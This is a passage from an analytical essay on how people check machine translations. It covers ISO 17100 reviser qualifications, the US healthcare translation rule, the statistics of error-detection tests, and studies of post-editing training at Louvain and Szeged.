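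The rule also defines the checker in more detail than the check. It requires the translator to "review" the text, a word that in ISO 17100 means reading the translation without the source. The rule does not adopt ISO's definition, and it would make little sense if the translator never looked at the original. Still, it does not require the translator to compare every sentence, so a hurried translator could skim the translation and approve it. A hospital would do better to ask for a revision in the ISO sense.

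The rule took effect in July 2024. In March 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that made English the official language of the United States and revoked an older order on services for people with limited English, but it did not amend Section 1557 or the rules under it. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity but left the machine translation requirement in place.

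### Why clients want a rule about people

Most buyers of translation cannot check what they buy. A hospital that orders a leaflet in Vietnamese may not find out about a wrong dose until a patient is hurt, and perhaps not even then. The client can more easily find out who checked the text than whether the check succeeded. With certification, the client can do so without interviewing every reviser.

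Documents also help to establish responsibility. ISO 17100 makes the company fully responsible for subcontracted work and requires it to keep evidence of the competence of translators, revisers and reviewers. If a client complains about the tablet leaflet, the company can show who revised it and why it considered that person qualified. A company that has to name a reviser will find it harder to skip the revision, though naming one does not make the English correct.

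A compulsory second person has a further advantage, because people can catch errors that others miss. If the first checker misses a share $m_1$ of the errors, and the second misses a share $m_2$ of those that remain, the share left in the final text is

$$m_1 m_2$$

Without software to help them, the Dutch freelancers missed 37.5% of the planted errors. If a second freelancer missed the same share of the remaining errors, only 14% of the original errors would be left. But the remaining errors may be harder than average to find, since a similar person has already overlooked them. If the second freelancer missed 80% of them, the second check would only reduce the share of errors missed from 37.5% to 30%.

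A second check therefore achieves less when the two people tend to miss the same things. In the experiment with Turkish engineers and translators, a second checker removed the repeated error in "deploy" only if they knew the word's technical meaning. ISO 17100 addresses this by requiring revisers to have experience in the subject. But it also requires both people to have a translator's qualification, which could make their knowledge more alike than a translator's and an engineer's.

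Clients could also match the check to the risk. *Risk management and post-editing competence* (Nitzke, Hansen-Schirra and Canfora, 2019) applies risk management to post-editing and proposes a decision model for post-editing jobs. The draft of ISO 18587 puts more emphasis on risk assessment and lists questions to help project managers decide whether a text suits non-human translation and post-editing. The American rule also uses risk, but it requires a qualified translator only for texts where a mistake would matter.

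### What a diploma does not measure

The ATC's interest in a strict standard is a reason to suspect professional self-protection, but it does not show that the standard is wrong. Translators benefit from a rule that only translators may check translations, and certified companies benefit when clients insist on a certificate. The ATC, whose committee members write about the revisions, also advertises paid training in ISO 17100. But translation companies have to pay for the qualified people the standard requires, so a looser rule would save them money.

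A more serious objection is that qualifications are a poor measure of checking skill. A translation degree shows that someone has learned to translate, and five years of work shows that they could keep finding clients, but neither shows how many wrong instructions they would notice in a fluent leaflet. Most of the engineers who post-edited about as well as professional translators would probably have lacked the full-time translation experience that the standards require.

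Companies could instead test candidates with planted errors, but a short test is unreliable. If a candidate finds each of $n$ errors with probability $p$, the chance of finding at least $c$ of them is

$$\sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

A company might want to hire people who find 80% of errors and reject those who find 60%. A test with 15 errors and a pass mark of 11 would fail 16% of the good candidates and pass 22% of the weaker ones. With 60 errors and a pass mark of 43, both figures would fall to about 4%. But a test with 60 errors would be 6,000 words long at the density used in the Dutch experiment, two critical errors in every 200 words. That is a lot for one candidate to check, and the company would need a new test for each language pair and perhaps each subject.

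Asking for a degree certificate costs much less than that. A company that employs the same revisers for years could collect the evidence gradually, by planting a few errors in sample texts and recording how many each person finds. ISO 17100 already requires companies to record how staff maintain their competence, through continuing practice and regular training or other means. The test results would be more informative than another certificate of attendance.

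Qualifications also exclude more people in some countries than in others. Balbo reports criticism that ISO 17100's requirements are Eurocentric and do not suit languages with few resources. A capable bilingual may have no way to qualify if their language has neither a university translation course nor enough paid work to support full-time translators. Checking may be most needed in these languages, because their machine drafts tend to be the worst. At WMT 2025, for example, the Maasai translations were largely unusable.

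The American definition avoids part of this problem by accepting demonstrated ability without a diploma, but it lets hospitals decide what counts as a demonstration. A hospital could give its nurse a careful test with planted errors, or it could just ask whether the nurse speaks good French. Requiring a fixed qualification at least prevents hospitals from relying on that question alone.

### Rules and everyday practice

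A certified company has agreed to follow a standard, but it may not do so in every job. Many translations, such as those the Turkish engineers wrote at work, never pass through a translation company.

Sulyok notes that companies that employ revisers usually choose them from among their translators, and that few people work only as revisers. Companies use translators as checkers partly because the standards require it, and the lack of any other kind of checker then makes the requirement look natural.

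A task force preparing the revision of ISO 17100 ran a worldwide survey that drew almost 200 responses. Such surveys can show which rules companies find impractical, but not whether a text is safer with a qualified translator than with a bilingual pharmacist, because a company that employs only translators has no pharmacists to compare them with.

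## How translator training changed when machines took over drafting

A translation degree is the most direct way to qualify as a reviser or post-editor under the ISO standards, so what these degrees teach affects how well people will check machine drafts. Students traditionally learned by translating texts themselves and having a teacher mark the results. Many now also learn to correct machine translations. Teachers disagree about how early to introduce this and how much unaided translation students still need.

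### From a separate course to every course

In 2002 Sharon O'Brien described the skills a post-editor needs and proposed a course that combined theory with practical exercises. Lefer and Bodart (2025), in *Student post-editing corpora*, place this among the first proposals for teaching post-editing. More followed in the mid-2010s, usually for a separate module on machine translation. These modules typically cover the history of the technology, the types of system, ways to evaluate their output, and the difference between light and full post-editing.

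A university can offer one post-editing module to all its translation students, whatever languages they work in, but it is then hard to give them all suitable practice. Maarit Koponen, who wrote about teaching such a course, said the main challenge was providing materials for every language pair. A student who translates from English into Finnish learns little from looking for errors in a French draft. In 2017 Christopher Mellinger argued that universities should spread post-editing across many courses instead. In a 2024 chapter on generative AI in the translation class, Nune Ayvazyan, Yu Hao and Anthony Pym made the same argument about translation technology in general.

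The European Master's in Translation (EMT), a network of university courses, publishes a list of what its graduates should be able to do. The 2009 list included knowing the possibilities and limits of machine translation. By 2017 the list also included post-editing to the level of quality a job required. The 2022 version put more emphasis on understanding where machine translation works and where it fails. These lists describe what students should have learned by graduation, so universities can decide when to teach it.

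Lefer and Bodart report that separate courses are still the norm. Hao and Pym found this in Australia and New Zealand, and attributed it to economies of scale, since one teacher can teach students from every language pair. Sánchez-Castany found that bachelor's degrees in Spain rarely built technology into their practical translation classes, possibly because some teachers had poor technical skills. Yet the teachers in Hao and Pym's study thought practice was the best way to learn post-editing.

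Employers put little pressure on universities to follow the EMT's list. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), fewer than half the respondents from translation companies and in-house language departments had heard of the network. Only 7% of the companies considered membership when hiring.

### When students should start post-editing

One argument for starting with unaided translation is that students may have to produce acceptable translations before they can recognise them, which Lesznyák considers possible. Some of the Hungarian students in her study could not decide whether a machine's wording was acceptable, and they tended to do worse at post-editing. More experience of translating, more practice in judging machine drafts or better knowledge of the two languages might each have helped them, and each would call for a different course.

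Unaided translation also forces students to read the source closely, while a draft offers them a wording before they have thought of their own. First-year post-editors told Lesznyák that they found it hard to get away from the machine's phrasing, although they didn't consider this a serious problem.

Some teachers worry that people who stop translating will lose the ability to do it. The programme of a March conference at ELTE, a university in Budapest, included a talk on "deskilling awareness" and a panel discussion called "Use it or lose it?" (ELTE, 2026). These sessions show that the concern is current, but not that post-editors have lost any skill.

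On the other side, teachers can argue that students should practise the work they will do. Both companies and freelancers told ELIS Research that they used machine translation in more than half of their translation work. Lefer and Bodart report that Pym and Hao describe generative AI, machine translation and translation software as the central parts of technology training today. If students use these tools only in a special course, they may never check a machine-translated contract in the class where they learn how contracts work.

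Pym does not want courses to teach only tools. He has also written, with Ayvazyan and Ester Torres-Simón, about which skills will resist automation. Lefer and Bodart cite that work in recommending that courses keep a strong focus on subject knowledge, mediation between cultures, critical thinking and creativity.

A ban on machine translation is also hard to enforce. Lesznyák had to leave some students out of her comparisons because they had not worked as she asked. Three who had translated unaided at the start of their degree post-edited at the end, and one did the reverse. If students ignore such an instruction in a research project that lasts two hours at most, they will probably ignore it in a year of homework. A teacher who wants unaided translation may have to supervise it in class.

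Post-editing is not clearly easier for beginners than translating. In Lesznyák's chapter *Materials*, twelve translation teachers rated one short text almost as difficult to post-edit (2.75 out of 5) as to translate (3.00). First-year students who post-edited it thought post-editing was faster than translating, but not easier.

Many courses mix the two approaches. In *¿Traducir o poseditar?* ("Translate or post-edit?"), Mendoza García (2026) describes the choice as a dilemma for teachers. She tried out post-editing of technical texts with third-year undergraduates in Spain who had already reached specialised translation. At UCLouvain in Belgium, master's students take a separate post-editing course in the second semester and also post-edit in their ordinary translation classes over both years.

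### Two years of post-editing at Louvain

UCLouvain had to train its teachers before it could spread post-editing across ordinary classes. From 2021 to 2023 the university paid for workshops and for a professional post-editor, who helped teachers choose suitable texts and mark the results. Marking is harder than with an ordinary translation because the teacher has to compare the source, the machine output and the student's version. A correct sentence might be the student's work or the machine's, and the student might have changed a sentence that didn't need it.

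Lefer and Bodart's project therefore built a marking system and a web application to go with it. The teacher first marks the errors in the machine's draft that students at that level should be able to find. The teacher then sorts each student's changes into types, such as successful, unnecessary or harmful. The application lists the marked errors that the student left unchanged and calculates a grade from the bonuses and penalties the teacher has chosen.

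The researchers used the marked texts to follow students' progress. One analysis covered 107 English–French legal and financial texts that 39 students had produced by correcting drafts from the neural version of DeepL. All the figures below except time are per 1,000 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 27 | 54 |
| Machine errors left in | 26 | 22 |
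| All errors in the final text | 38 | 30 |
| Minutes per 100 tokens | 13 | 16 |

Students corrected twice as many errors in the second year, but they also had more marked errors to correct. Adding the first two rows gives 53 errors per 1,000 tokens in Year 1 and 76 in Year 2, although Lefer and Bodart describe the drafts as similar in quality. Teachers may have marked more errors because they expected more of older students. The share of errors corrected is a fairer measure, and it rose from 51% to 71%, ignoring the few errors that students tried to correct but got wrong.

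If the extra errors were subtle, this understates how much students improved. Other differences between the years could have made the improvement look larger than it was. All 27 of the first-year texts came from two class exercises, while 40 of the 80 second-year texts came from exams, where students had a stronger reason to be careful. Students also spent more time on each text in the second year. Only 17 of the 39 students contributed work in both years.

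Ten students contributed at least two texts each year. All ten made more successful corrections in Year 2, but they differed in whether they overlooked fewer errors or introduced fewer new ones. Six became slower, two worked at about the same speed and two became faster. Everybody followed the same programme, so the figures can't show whether the separate course, the practice in other classes or the ordinary translation work helped.

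Students close to graduation still left about 30 errors per 1,000 tokens. Lefer and Bodart point out that some of the edited texts were worse than the machine's draft because the students had missed errors and added their own, as the Spanish students did with ChatGPT's drafts. To give students more practice at noticing errors, the university worked with the European Commission's translation department to develop a teaching unit that treated detection as a separate exercise. Students found and classified errors in machine translations using a list of error types based on MQM.

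### What the Szeged figures measure

Lesznyák followed master's students at the University of Szeged in Hungary who began their two-year degree in 2020 or 2021. In September of their first year, some translated a 127-word English abstract about bilingualism into Hungarian from scratch, and others post-edited a draft that DeepL's neural system had produced in 2020. They repeated the task in May of their second year. Everyone could use the internet, but the students translating from scratch were told to avoid machine translation.

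Two raters counted the errors in each text without weighting them by severity. The number of students is in brackets.

| Average errors | First year, unaided (16) | First year, with draft (15) | Second year, unaided (11) | Second year, with draft (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11.44 | 7.87 | 8.32 | 6.44 |
| Fluency | 5.41 | 4.83 | 4.91 | 2.50 |
| Style | 6.63 | 6.03 | 5.77 | 5.53 |
| Terminology | 3.63 | 3.43 | 3.77 | 4.28 |
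| Total | 27.09 | 22.17 | 22.77 | 18.75 |

Lesznyák's table gives 2.05 for the second-year post-editors' fluency errors, but her text gives 2.50. The text must be right, because the column adds up to 18.75 only with 2.50, and the published significance test result also fits only that figure.

At the end of the degree, the post-editors made about four fewer errors than the unaided translators. Lesznyák's first-year results show that this was not mainly because post-editing had taught them more. The post-editors were already 4.9 errors ahead in September of the first year, when they had barely begun their training, and the gap then shrank slightly.

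Lesznyák assigned students to a way of working for the test, but both groups had the same ordinary translation training between tests, with no special teaching in post-editing. The difference in totals therefore mostly measures how much DeepL's draft helped. However, Lesznyák does not describe the assignment as random, and she warns that such small groups may not have been balanced.

Comparing the same students at the beginning and the end is a better way to look for learning. Ten students translated unaided both times, and thirteen post-edited both times. Lesznyák gives these averages for them.

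| Average errors | Unaided, first year | Unaided, second year | With draft, first year | With draft, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.65 | 8.30 | 7.19 | 6.46 |
| Fluency | 5.55 | 5.10 | 4.31 | 2.69 |
| Style | 5.80 | 5.85 | 5.96 | 5.58 |
| Terminology | 3.40 | 3.90 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Total | 25.40 | 23.15 | 21.12 | 19.12 |

The difference between the two groups' improvement is

$$(25.40 - 23.15) - (21.12 - 19.12) = 2.25 - 2.00 = 0.25$$

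errors, in favour of the unaided translators. With so few people, that is no evidence of a difference. Nor is it good evidence that the groups improved equally, because the 95% confidence interval extends about four errors in either direction.

Lesznyák calls the post-editors' improvement more pronounced because only their total showed a statistically significant fall. On average they improved slightly less, but their changes varied much less from person to person, which made it easier to rule out chance. Her other conclusion, that students became somewhat better at post-editing without special training in it, is better supported. However, the study had no comparison group of students who were studying English but not translation, so some of the improvement may have come from two more years of using English.

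After two years of translation training, the post-editors' total fell by two errors, with fluency accounting for 1.62 of the drop. Fluency errors were mostly mistakes of grammar and spelling, which a careful reader can find in the Hungarian alone. The post-editors were not clearly better at accuracy, which requires comparing the two texts. Their accuracy errors fell by only 0.73, which was not significant. The unaided translators' accuracy errors fell by 2.35, which was not quite significant, and the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly.

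DeepL's draft helped more with accuracy than two years of training did. At the end of their degree, the unaided translators still made 8.30 accuracy errors on average, more than the 7.19 that the post-editors made at the start. The post-editors' totals do not separate the errors they missed in DeepL's draft from those they introduced. A student who changed nothing would have had exactly DeepL's errors, so a low total alone doesn't prove that the student checked well.

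Lesznyák is particularly worried about terminology, where the post-editors' errors rose significantly. She suggests that students used poor sources and that nobody had warned them about the machine's weaknesses. A colleague who studied how Szeged students worked on a legal text found that they often relied on doubtful online dictionaries and sometimes looked nothing up. But the two raters agreed poorly on terminology errors and may not have consistently followed the rule to count a repeated error only once, so the way they counted may explain part of the rise.

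Because of dropouts and switches, the unaided students Lesznyák followed were also stronger, on average, than the full group that had started. Sixteen students translated unaided in the first year, but only ten of them did so again. Those ten had averaged 25.4 errors in the first test, and Lesznyák's averages imply about 30 for the other six.

### An experiment on training that nobody has run

No published study seems to have tested whether students trained mainly on machine drafts are later as good at noticing errors as students trained to translate unaided. Lesznyák believes hers is the only study to have followed post-editing skill over time. Lefer and Bodart's analysis now does so too, but neither study compared different kinds of training.

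A proper test would measure new students' knowledge of both languages and assign them at random to different programmes. Two programmes would test the order of teaching. Both would include the same total hours of unaided translation and of post-editing, but one would begin with a year of unaided translation, while the other would mix the two from the first week. The hours would have to match because students who start post-editing earlier usually do more of it by graduation, so the effect of order could be confused with the effect of amount. A third programme, consisting mostly of post-editing, could test whether students need much unaided translation at all.

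All the students should then check the same drafts from a current system because, as Lesznyák notes, output from 2020 no longer reflects what machine translation can do. Some of the planted errors should be visible in the translation alone, and others only by comparison with the source. Students should mark the errors before they correct anything. They should also translate a text unaided, to show how much weaker the post-editing programme had left them as translators. Lesznyák suggests testing her own graduates again after two or three years. Retesting would be useful here too, since any difference might disappear once everybody was working as a post-editor.

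The number of students is an obstacle. The Szeged post-editors' improvement had a standard deviation of 2.64 errors. If a new study had a similar spread, then for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two errors between programmes, each would need about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2.64^2}{2^2} \approx 28$$

students who stayed until the end. That would be enough to detect a difference as large as the post-editors' whole improvement over two years. Detecting a difference of one accuracy error would take nearly 90 students in each programme. The Szeged project recruited 113 in total between 2020 and 2024, for two different texts and two ways of working, so several universities would probably have to run the experiment together.

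Until then, both sides of the argument about order rely on assumptions about how skills transfer. Those who want unaided translation first assume that writing translations makes students better at checking them. Those who start with machine drafts assume that students can learn to judge a sentence without having written many. The Szeged results fit either assumption. The Louvain results show that students can get better at post-editing during a mixed programme. That offers some reassurance to a university that already has one, but doesn't help it choose the proportions.

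### Fewer people to train

Fewer people may be applying to train as translators. In a 2025 survey by ELIS Research, university staff said they were worried about falling student numbers, almost one in four freelancers said they were considering giving up freelance work, and translation companies reported a drop in staff. Most of the 1,322 respondents were freelancers or people connected with universities, and ELIS Research warns that their answers are opinions, which also reflect the general mood of the market.

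The British figures are firmer, but they concern language degrees in general, not translation degrees. The number of students fell by 36%, from 125,900 in 2012/13 to 80,100 in 2023/24, according to Translatio's *ITI steps up advocacy for UK language education* (2026). Since 2014, 28 universities have closed modern languages degrees. ITI, the professional body for British translators and interpreters, says undergraduate enrolments in language and area studies have fallen by 20% since 2020. It describes a vicious circle in which course closures leave fewer linguists to become translators and language teachers, so fewer pupils study languages. ITI has an interest in protecting these degrees, but it takes its enrolment figures from a report by the Higher Education Policy Institute.

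Language degrees supply students for translation courses. In the Szeged project, 106 of the 113 students had a first degree in modern languages, according to Lesznyák. If British master's courses recruit in a similar way, a fall in language degrees will reduce their student numbers a few years later. Fewer people would then have a translation degree, which is the simplest proof of competence under the ISO standards.

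The other ways to qualify as a reviser may also become harder. Without a translation degree, a reviser needs years of full-time translation experience. People entering the profession now may spend much of their time correcting machine drafts, which does not count toward that experience under ISO 17100.

Companies that can't find enough trained translators could recruit bilingual engineers or nurses and teach them to look for errors, as the Louvain students did with the European Commission's list. Those recruits might become good checkers without having translated for a living. Researchers could then study checkers with no professional translation experience, a group that hardly exists today.
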